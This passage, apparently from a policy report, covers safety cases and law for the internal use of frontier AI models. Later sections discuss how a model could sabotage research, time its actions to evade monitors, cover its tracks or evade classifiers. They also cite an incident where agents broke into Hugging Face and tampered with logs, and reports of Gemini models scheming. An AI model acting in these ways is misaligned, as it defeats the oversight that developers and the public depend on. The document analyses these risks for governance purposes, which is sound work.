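New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. Its clauses on internal use are almost the same as California's, but a few are stricter. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, and a state office must agree to any reporting schedule other than the quarterly one. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework expressly counts as a violation.

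Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Like a licence, the statement must be in place before internal use, but it covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, not the safety of a particular model. It lasts two years. Kwon and Casper see some value in it, since California has no register of the developers its law covers, but they note that it won't show which models those developers run internally. The state office can make rules and require further information in the statement, but it seems doubtful that it could use these powers to require a safety argument for each model.

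Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the other two states' definitions and structure. It also requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use. It adds a requirement that developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later.

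A compliance audit is only as demanding as the framework the company is audited against. If a company has promised a safety case before internal use, the auditor can ask for the document, check who accepted it, and compare its date with the day staff first used the model. If the company has promised only to "consider" internal risks, the auditor can check only that it did so. The audit may come many months after use began, but it should still discourage companies from writing their justification afterwards, which neither of the other two states has a routine way to detect.

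### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce the risks from developing and using them. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. It applies only to companies that have signed it, and other providers must show compliance another way.

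The content the Code requires is closer to a safety case than anything in the state laws. Signatories must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. They must also give a "detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", which is a claim about an outcome. Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead with a model's development, sale or use only if it finds the risks acceptable, and the glossary's definition of use includes the company's own. So a signatory must justify internal use before it begins, but only to itself. It chooses its own criteria for what is acceptable, and no regulator has to agree.

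All this assumes that the Act reaches models used only inside a company. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls that an open question. The argument that it does rests on the difference between a model and a system, which is a model plus the interface and tools that make it usable. The Act covers a company that puts an AI system "into service", which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying the system "for own use". A developer that connects its new model to its code repository and gives staff access has arguably done this.

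That brings the system under the Act, but the systemic-risk duties apply to the model, and the Act covers models only when a company places them on the market. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational use inside a company, because nearly all of them need to be connected to tools to be useful.

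The recital also supports the other side, because it exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that books meeting rooms easily fits the exemption. A model that designs experiments and writes code for the company's next commercial model is much harder to call inessential, though the company might reply that it could have built the product more slowly without it. Recitals guide interpretation but don't impose duties, so neither side has a very secure argument.

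Kwon and Casper's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their claim that European regulators will learn little about internal-only models. Their reason is that the detailed Model Report, which contains the justification, is due only when a company places a model on the market. If Recital 97 treats internal models as already on the market, the report should be due for them too. Otherwise, regulators get little more than a high-level framework and reports of serious incidents.

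Article 2(6), one of the Act's two exemptions for research, excludes systems and models that a company has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company could argue that this covers a model that does AI research. Kwon and Casper answer that the exemption is for cases such as a model that scientists deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, and that speeding up the development of a commercial product doesn't count. The word "sole" supports their reading, since the same model usually does other work too, such as drafting contracts and fixing the website. It gives them less support when the model is a prototype that only researchers use and that the company never intends to sell.

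Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that happen before a system is placed on the market or put into service. If giving staff access counts as putting a system into service, the exclusion ends when they get access. Otherwise, the company can treat all internal use of the model as development. Much of this use happens in the United States, which makes it less clear whether the Act applies. Pistillo examines whether it could apply through Article 2(1)(c), which covers systems whose output is used in the EU. That provision might cover a model in California that writes code for a European product.

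### What an internal-use report should contain

The state laws specify very little about what a report on internal use must contain. In their April 2026 guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single format meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU. They separate harm that a model causes on its own initiative from harm that an employee or contractor causes with it. For each, the developer would discuss means, motive and opportunity. The table lists the main evidence they ask for.

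| Factor | Harm by the model itself | Harm by an employee or contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Results on research and engineering tests; the share of the company's own coding tasks the model can do; its ability to recognise tests and hide its reasoning | How much more help it gives with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do; how well it resists attempts to defeat its refusals |
| Motive | Behaviour when it appears to be unobserved; cases of cheating on tasks; study of its internal workings; misbehaviour during real use | Background checks; breaches of security rules; how the company deals with staff who cause concern |
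| Opportunity | Its tasks and permissions; how much of its code enters production without human review; how often monitors catch known bad behaviour | How many people have each level of access, including to versions with fewer safeguards; logging; approval for sensitive actions |

The threshold for including misbehaviour is low so that readers see warning signs as well as confirmed cases. Developers should set out the best counterarguments to their conclusions, admit uncertainty, and give reasons for leaving out any category of evidence. Details about insiders go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use them as a guide.

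A system needs a report if it is riskier than anything the developer has released, perhaps because it is more capable or because the developer has removed its refusals. The developer should provide a new safety case if the system undermines the previous one or if none exists yet. Delaney and colleagues allow 14 days for an update when new facts have undermined the old argument. A quarterly report covers the combined effect of many small changes.

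The guide calls the argument inside the report a safety case, and a good argument might well serve as one. But the guide has no step that would stop a company from using a model if the argument were unconvincing. Under the 14-day schedule, an upgraded model could change the company's code for two weeks before anyone outside the company saw the safety case. The guide acknowledges that "reporting alone is not sufficient".

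The legal standard is easier to apply to some dangers than to others. The developer has to argue that internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose. This comparison makes sense for an employee who wants help with a weapon, since they could ask a public chatbot instead. It doesn't help much with sabotage by the model, because a public chatbot has no access to the company's training code. To turn its report into a case for approval, a developer would need a separate standard for sabotage and someone with the power to refuse.

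### Bills that would require approval first

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a federal bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. Companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The bill would also permanently ban AI superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

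For internal use, the authorisation to develop matters most, because approval before deployment would come too late if "deploy" turned out to mean release to others, as it does in California. But a permit to develop a model would have to rest on forecasts, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A company could therefore hold the permit without having shown that the finished model was safe for its staff to use. The new department's inspectors might fill this gap. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure.

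The bill is still in committee. Wilkins wrote after the November elections that it was gaining support in the incoming Democratic majority, but that moderate Democrats might not back it. President Trump would also have to sign it or Congress override his veto, and his administration has strongly supported faster AI development.

Other proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model without requiring the developer to get approval first. Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Under powers like these, a developer could use its model unless an official found out about it and objected.

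Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that explicitly mentions internal use. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that independent evaluators from a Commerce Department registry could assess AI companies and would have 72 hours to report any imminent catastrophic threat. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The evaluators could alert officials to a model the public hasn't seen, but no one could act unless the threat were imminent and on the same scale as in SB 53. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and the Senate draft would override state AI laws too. If Congress passed either draft as written, developers could lose some of their state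 reporting duties on internal use without gaining a duty to justify that use beforehand.

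## Stating the claim and choosing an acceptable level of risk

No law yet specifies what a developer must prove before its staff start using a new model, so whoever writes the safety case has to decide. That decision becomes the case's main claim, which all the arguments and evidence must support. "Our new model is safe for internal use" is a poor claim because a reviewer cannot test it. It doesn't specify which uses and harms it covers or how much risk counts as safe. It also has no expiry date, so it would still seem to apply after engineers had retrained the model and connected it to something new.

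### A claim that a reviewer can check

Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to specify the system and its safeguards, the setting, the developer's assumptions, the uses the case doesn't cover, how long it remains valid, and which changes would require a new one. The table applies these requirements to a hypothetical developer whose engineers want to use a new model for research.

| Part of the claim | Too vague | Precise enough to check |
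|---|---|---|
| Model | Our new model | One named version, with its trained refusals in place |
| Tools | The usual development tools | It can read research code and propose changes, but cannot merge them or reach the internet |
| Staff and tasks | Internal users | 300 research engineers, for writing and running experiments |
| Harms | Serious harm | Any event that kills 1,000 or more people, through the model's own actions or a user's misuse |
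| Acceptable risk | Low | A chance below 1 in 40,000 |
| Period | Until further notice | 90 days of use, counting harm whenever it occurs |
| What voids the claim | Major changes | Further training, a new tool or team, the loss of a safeguard, or any attempt by the model to evade monitoring |

Naming the version does not fully identify the system. Kwon and Casper point out that staff may be able to rewrite an internal model's standing instructions, adjust its behavioural guidelines or change which other software it works with. Customers can rarely do this. An engineer could quickly turn the system the safety case covers into a different one without retraining it, so the claim should state who may change these settings and within what limits.

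*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) offers a useful way to divide tasks. It defines privileged tasks as those that materially shape a developer's research or infrastructure, including AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. A claim that covers only unprivileged tasks, such as drafting emails, is much easier to defend, but it excludes most of what a developer wants its best model for. The developer must also enforce that limit, and Buhl and colleagues note that a case may have to explain how it will prevent uses outside its scope. A written rule will not stop an engineer from pasting evaluation code into the email assistant, but a permission setting might.

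Defining which harms count needs the most care. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) advises deciding where and when a harm must occur to count, and how directly the model must have caused it. It suggests that counting harm over 12 months would fit the business cycle, but acknowledges that this could miss a biological weapon that takes years to build. A 12-month period would also miss much of the harm from sabotage, since a model could corrupt its successor this year and the successor could do the damage three years later. The paper also suggests counting only first-order effects, those that stem directly from developing, deploying or using the AI. That keeps the calculation manageable, but a developer could use it to exclude harm done through later models, which is one of the main reasons for worrying about internal use. A developer that cannot estimate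 this harm should say so in the safety case instead of choosing a definition that excludes it.

The figure of 1 in 40,000 is a quarter of an annual limit of 1 in 10,000, because the claim covers only 90 days. Koessler and colleagues explain that a limit should be stricter when it covers a shorter period or fewer kinds of harm, because it then applies to a smaller part of the total risk. A developer that accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 in each of four consecutive cases would accept about 1 in 2,500 over the year.

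### Ways to set the bar

Safety engineers often set a maximum probability for a given severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In a sketch of a safety case for an AI model, Buhl and colleagues use a probability of less than 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills 1,000 or more people, but they stress that the sketch only illustrates the format.

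These figures may not give an AI developer a clear standard to copy, because regulators disagree widely once many people could die at once. For an event killing 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which British authorities accept a risk of 1 in a million a year from transporting dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities accept only 1 in 100 billion from fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, so a developer could probably find a precedent for the level of risk it prefers.

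If a developer commits to a numerical risk limit before seeing any results, it cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can still bias the estimate in its own favor, though, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe reliably. To make such bias harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario into steps and asking a different assessor to estimate each one, so that no single assessor determines the overall estimate.

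A developer can also define acceptable risk by comparison with what already exists. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, and makers of self-driving cars commonly argue that their cars are at least as safe as a human driver. AI developers often compare a model with rivals' public models and ask how much risk it adds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that this baseline keeps moving, so each company can add a little risk to the last company's model until the total is large, even though no single step looked alarming. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

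For sabotage, the people who would otherwise do the work are a better benchmark than a public chatbot. Companies already accept some risk that an engineer with access to the code will sabotage it. But a model no more likely than the average engineer to attempt sabotage could still be much more dangerous, because thousands of copies would share any flaw it has, whereas engineers have different motives and mostly watch one another.

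A third standard, which engineers took from British health and safety law, is risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For internal use, ALARP is helpful in judging particular safeguards. A developer that wanted to skip the kind of monitoring OpenAI uses on Astra would have to show that the cost of the extra computing was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Showing only that monitoring was expensive would not be enough.

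Critics call ALARP vague and say it stifles innovation, but its more basic weakness for AI is that the practicable safeguards may not be good enough. A developer could truthfully claim to use them all and still be running an enormous risk. Many industries therefore also set a maximum acceptable risk, which applies regardless of the cost of meeting it, and require risk below that maximum to be reduced as far as practicable.

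When risk estimates are poor, developers have to rely more on expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform decisions about AI but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. They suggest that developers use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design, and then rely mostly on those thresholds. That is reasonable, but in a safety case for internal use, the experts may work for the company and may be waiting to use the model themselves. They should at least write down beforehand which findings would lead them to oppose its use.

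For most developers, a combination of approaches is probably best. The developer would publish a numerical ceiling on risk in advance, reduce risk beneath it to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and ask experts to estimate the risk as a range and explain why they think it falls below the ceiling. Comparisons with other companies' models would count only for misuse, where staff could get the same help elsewhere.

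### "Acceptable" without a number

None of the three leading developers' frameworks works like this. Google requires residual risk to be "acceptable" before high-risk internal use of a model that has reached one of its research levels, but gives no probability. Its assessment may consider the quality of the safeguards, the scale of use and the model's record. It may also consider how likely a person or the model is to bypass or disable the safeguards, how much harm would follow, and how much more capable the model may become after the assessment.

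These are sensible things to weigh, but Google doesn't say how much each one counts or name any finding that would make a deployment unacceptable. A reviewer learns that a model with a bad record needs stronger safeguards, but not how much stronger. According to Google's glossary, the Critical Capability Levels determine what is acceptable, but those levels describe what a model can do and include no probability of harm. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". A decision-maker could favour either safety or innovation and still claim to have followed the policy.

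OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's policy at 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

Vague wording can also cause problems for the company that wrote it. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy asks for "a compelling argument" that a model does not significantly increase the likelihood that individuals or small teams cause a catastrophe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later described its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons as too loosely specified for it to say confidently whether a model had crossed it. Anthropic added that the upper threshold, read literally, covered "many models already". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes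 the industry's thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and argues that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" is too loose for anyone to enforce consistently.

A reviewer who reads "1 in 10,000" can ask where the number came from, compare it with the limits used in other industries and argue that it should be 1 in a million, none of which is possible if the safety case says only that the risk is "acceptable". Companies can reply that a made-up probability would only look rigorous, which is a fair objection to treating the number as a measurement but not to stating it.

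### Should the bar be looser or stricter than for release?

Some people expect internal use to be safer than release because fewer people are involved, and Anterola and colleagues reach that conclusion for cyberattacks. They estimate harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success, then scaling the result by how much exposure each kind of access creates. For a model about as capable as Mythos Preview, their central estimate of the extra harm from public access was roughly $68 billion a year. Exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to reduce this to $1 billion. Internal-only use was the only arrangement that clearly fell within their acceptable range. They say the scaling factors are their own uncited guesses, so the ranking of access arrangements deserves more trust than the dollar figures.

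Google's exemption for internal use at its misuse levels reflects a similar view. Internal use is also easier to stop, because a system like OpenAI's Control Room can halt an internal job in under a minute, while nobody can recall model weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

Kwon and Casper argue for more caution because internal models often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the models customers use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* raises the same concern about safeguards but calls it speculative because outsiders see so little. Ziosi and colleagues add that outsiders know little about how companies approve internal use, so the newest models may get the least scrutiny.

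The two sides are mostly describing different harms. Anterola and colleagues count attacks in which a model helps a human attacker, a figure that depends heavily on how many people have access. For automated AI research, which has no single route to harm, they instead propose measuring whether a model pushes AI progress above its usual trend. Sabotage by the model depends very little on the number of users, because one careless employee with access to the right repository is enough, and a few hundred researchers can set agents working on millions of tasks. Shutting the model down would not undo the damage. The developer would still have to find every line of code it had written over six months, and every later model trained with that code.

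Having fewer users is a reason to expect less harm, which makes a given risk limit easier to meet, but it does not make a given chance of mass death more acceptable. If anything, the usual arguments for tolerating risk are weaker before release. Koessler and colleagues would allow a looser limit where an activity brings greater benefits, but the early benefits of internal use go mainly to the company, while most of the people who could die in a catastrophe are outside it. So a developer has good reason to apply the same limit to internal use as to release, and to argue separately that it meets that limit for misuse and for sabotage. Google partly does this already. At its research levels, high-risk internal use and release go through the same process and need the same kind of approval.

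### A worked risk budget

Suppose that a developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its internal agents cause an event killing 1,000 or more people. Every number in this example is illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. The agents carry out 10 million tasks a year, about 27,000 a day. If each task carries the same risk, the limit per task is the annual budget divided by the number of tasks:

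1/10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1/100,000,000,000

Each task may therefore carry at most a 1 in 100 billion chance of causing the catastrophe. This limit holds even if the tasks are related, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can never exceed the sum of the individual chances. The annual budget is also generous, since the British authorities in Koessler and colleagues' survey treat a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event with 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. If the budget were instead Buhl and colleagues' illustrative 1 in 10 million, the limit per task would be 1 in 100 trillion.

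The developer does not have to divide the risk budget evenly among tasks. If 1% of the tasks are privileged, it might give them nine-tenths of the budget, which allows each of those 100,000 tasks a risk of about 1 in a billion. The other 9.9 million tasks would then have to stay below about 1 in a trillion each, which is plausible only if the agents doing them cannot reach anything important.

The budget also has to cover every route to harm. American space regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and rarely explain how to add them up. A developer could therefore approve several risks that each looked acceptable without noticing that together they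 exceeded its limit.

No developer could confirm a figure like 1 in 100 billion by running tests, and a model's record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of what it would do with a rare chance to cause harm. Safeguards relax the requirement because they would stop most harmful attempts. Suppose, pessimistically, that every attempt that gets past the safeguards causes the catastrophe. If a monitor misses 1 harmful attempt in 1,000, the model could make an attempt on 1 task in 100 million without exceeding the risk budget. If the developer adds a second safeguard, such as human approval of sensitive actions, that also fails 1 time in 1,000, and the two fail independently, both would miss the same attempt only 1 time in a million.

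| Safeguards | Chance that an attempt gets through | Tolerable rate of attempts | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Certain | 1 in 100 billion tasks | 1 every 10,000 years |
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million tasks | 1 every 10 years |
| Two, independent | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 100 |
| Two, where the second misses a tenth of what the first misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million tasks | 1 |

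With two independent safeguards, the developer could apparently tolerate a model that attempted mass murder 100 times a year. Few people would want to work with such a model, and the result depends almost entirely on the safeguards being independent. In the last row, each safeguard may still fail 1 time in 1,000 on its own, but the two tend to fail on the same attempts, so the tolerable number of attempts falls from 100 a year to one.

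Safeguards around an AI agent can fail together for several reasons. The monitor may be closely related to the model it watches and share its blind spots. The monitor and the human reviewer may both rely on the agent's logs, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked on tampering with theirs. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI's on-call staff let that evaluation continue after they were alerted. A model that can disguise sabotage well enough to fool an automated monitor can probably fool a tired engineer as well. It could also time its sabotage to evade both safeguards, whereas the failure of an aircraft bolt doesn't depend on whether an inspector is watching.

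Anterola and colleagues meet the same problem when they model attacks as a chain of steps. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Their cyber model leaves out some of the correlation between steps. For biological weapons, they propose estimating each step for a given level of attacker, because a team skilled enough to get through one difficult step is more likely to get through the next. Similarly, an AI model capable enough to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next.

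They also allow for steps that an attacker can complete in more than one way. If a model has three separate ways past a monitor, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the monitor fails about 3 times in 1,000 when the model tries them all. A developer that tested only one of them would unknowingly report a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

A reviewer who sees two failure rates multiplied together should therefore ask how often the second safeguard caught attempts that had already got past the first. The developer can measure this by sending its human reviewers the simulated attacks that its monitor missed. If it has tested the two safeguards only separately, the cautious assumption is that the second adds nothing, which in this example cuts the tolerable number of attempts from a hundred a year to one every ten years.

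## Arguing that the model is unable to cause severe harm

A developer that can show its model is incapable of a harm has a much simpler case to make. It doesn't need to estimate how often the model would attempt the harm, or how often two safeguards would miss the same attempt, because any attempt would fail. This inability argument has four steps:

1. Causing the harm in this setting requires a certain capability.
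2. If the model had that capability, the developer's tests would reveal it.
3. The tests do not reveal it.
4. So the model lacks the capability and cannot cause the harm in this setting.

Google relies on a version of this argument throughout its Frontier Safety Framework. It treats a model that reaches none of the framework's Critical Capability Levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, "because it should not possess the capabilities required". Google writes no safety case for such a model and bases its decision on the capability assessment alone.

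Makers of child-resistant medicine bottles reason similarly. A toddler has to open the bottle to get at the pills, a trial with toddlers would show whether they can, and nearly all of them fail. The reasoning goes wrong if a parent leaves the cap off, because the child then needs no skill, or if the toddlers in the trial could have opened the bottle but lost interest. It also stops holding as children grow. Inability arguments about AI models face all three problems, and the company making the argument is usually also training its models to be more capable.

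A model can also fail a test by chance. One that succeeds on 1 attempt in 100 would still fail 50 attempts in a row about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61), so after 50 failures testers could say with 95% confidence only that the success rate was below about 6%. If agents carry out thousands of tasks a day, a success rate of 1% could be more than enough to cause severe harm. Google allows for this in its cybersecurity tests by making between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). That is the right way to score a test for an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the model can't do something, not just that it usually doesn't.

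### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, by a model in use inside the company. They were mainly worried that such a model would sabotage code, research or people's decisions. Their top-level claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They argued for it from two premises:

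- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. Phuong and colleagues defended the stealth requirement by comparing models with employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would have to be as good at concealment as those few people. For situational awareness, they cited expert opinion that a model must understand its circumstances before it can strategically deceive its overseers.

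Severe harm would require both stealth and situational awareness, so a model that lacked either one would be safe, and the safety case could still hold if the developer were wrong about the other. Google DeepMind tested for both, with five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth evaluations gave the model a devious objective and checked whether it could achieve it without raising suspicion. In one, the model was a customer-support agent that could resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checked for violations and penalised them. The situational-awareness evaluations checked whether the model could recognise that it was an agent running in a particular environment, with limits it might be able to change.

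Phuong and colleagues concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. They expected this to hold for its immediate successors over about four months. The approach is attractive because the developer doesn't have to prove that the model is aligned, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Its assumptions are also more explicit than those in most public justifications for deploying an AI model.

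### The same argument applied to Gemini 3 Pro

Google reran these tests on Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025. The model solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, though the report mentions five stealth evaluations in its threat modelling. Google used 50 attempts for nearly every model it compared, and tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro that it judged similar to the final one. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were broadly like those of the Gemini 2.5 models, with gains on two situational-awareness tests and a much lower score on one stealth test. Google decided that the model had not reached either of its two levels for misalignment. It called the whole approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

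The inability argument still mattered in practice. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts agreed that this might occasionally affect users, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. That is a legitimate use of an inability argument, but the developer has evidence of bad behaviour and is relying on the tests to show that the behaviour cannot cause severe harm. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* adds to this evidence, reporting that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios and that Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5.

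Other outside testers tested more directly whether the model could sabotage AI research. They found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe by itself in this way during internal use. A sabotage test is better evidence than a stealth test because it measures the ability people fear, of which stealth is only a part. To rely on a stealth test, a developer would first have to prove that the model needs stealth to cause harm.

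For its two AI research levels, Google used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. It left out two tasks that needed internet access and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the Gemini 2.5 models' scores on two tasks and scored about the same on the rest, which left its total well below the alert threshold. Google concluded from this that the model could neither automate a research team's work nor substantially accelerate AI progress.

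The conclusion about automation is much better supported than the one about acceleration, because a tool can make engineers much faster without being able to replace any of them. Google responds that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that does badly even on this part is unlikely to speed up the whole. This argument makes sense while scores are low. Once a model does well, the benchmark is no longer evidence of inability, but it also doesn't show that the model can do the rest of a researcher's job, so the developer lacks evidence either way when it most needs it.

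### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) reports on a review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Together they had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method under which a finished case should leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone to avoid groupthink, and the group aimed to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

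The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The published review contains no reply from the company, but the reviewers understood from the early exchange that the claim was deliberately broad. On this account, Google DeepMind assumed that its oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the case depends on oversight about as much as on inability, and it would need evidence that the oversight works.

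Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed the case, first had trouble working out what it covered. Phuong and colleagues had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome, and whether the "model" included the software, memory and tools that turn a language model into an agent. The reviewers wrote their own description of such an agent, with eleven components, and pointed out that the tests had examined only the language model. They also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

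#### Whether severe harm requires stealth

The premise that severe harm requires top human-level stealth depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind described its support for this claim as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph and no worked examples. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change went through a privileged channel and ordinary checks failed to stop it, even though nobody was hiding anything.

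Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike qualifies. Both events were also accidents that became obvious almost at once. A model trying to corrupt its successor would need its changes to go unnoticed for months, which takes more concealment than pushing out one disastrous update. The examples therefore refute the general premise, but not the narrower one that slow sabotage of research requires stealth. The reviewers respond that AI systems produce so much code that people can't examine each change closely, so a model could get flawed work past them without being especially good at hiding it.

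They had fewer objections to the idea that a scheming model needs some situational awareness, but thought the cited sources didn't show how much. One of those sources describes failures that require none, such as a model learning the wrong goal in training. An engineer can also give the model awareness it lacks, for example by pasting a description of the company's network into its instructions.

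Barrett and colleagues also described routes to harm that depend mainly on an employee's mistake. In one scenario, a researcher set up a safety test with too many privileges and an open internet connection, and an agent obtained credentials and established itself outside the company. They judged that the agent would need cybersecurity and long-term planning skills, and that stealth and situational awareness would be helpful but not necessary. The review is dated 27 April 2026, less than three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's staff had let that test continue despite an alert, so the agents did not need perfect concealment. The damage was well below anyone's definition of severe, but the incident is better evidence against the stealth premise than either of the reviewers' historical examples, because it involved AI agents inside a leading developer.

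#### Whether the tests show inability

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They sorted their answers into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because numbers would have been too subjective. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, and that it does not reliably behave as the situational-awareness tests require. They found only weak confirmation of the stronger claims the safety case needs, namely that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in real use.

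The table shows what the tests measure and how much weight the reviewers thought they could bear.

| Tests | What they measure | The reviewers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Covering tracks | Whether the model can carry out a subversive act and remove the traces | Among the strongest evidence, because it combines several skills of concealment |
| Evading a classifier | Whether the model can express prohibited content without an automatic monitor noticing | Also comparatively strong, since it tests evasion of an active monitor |
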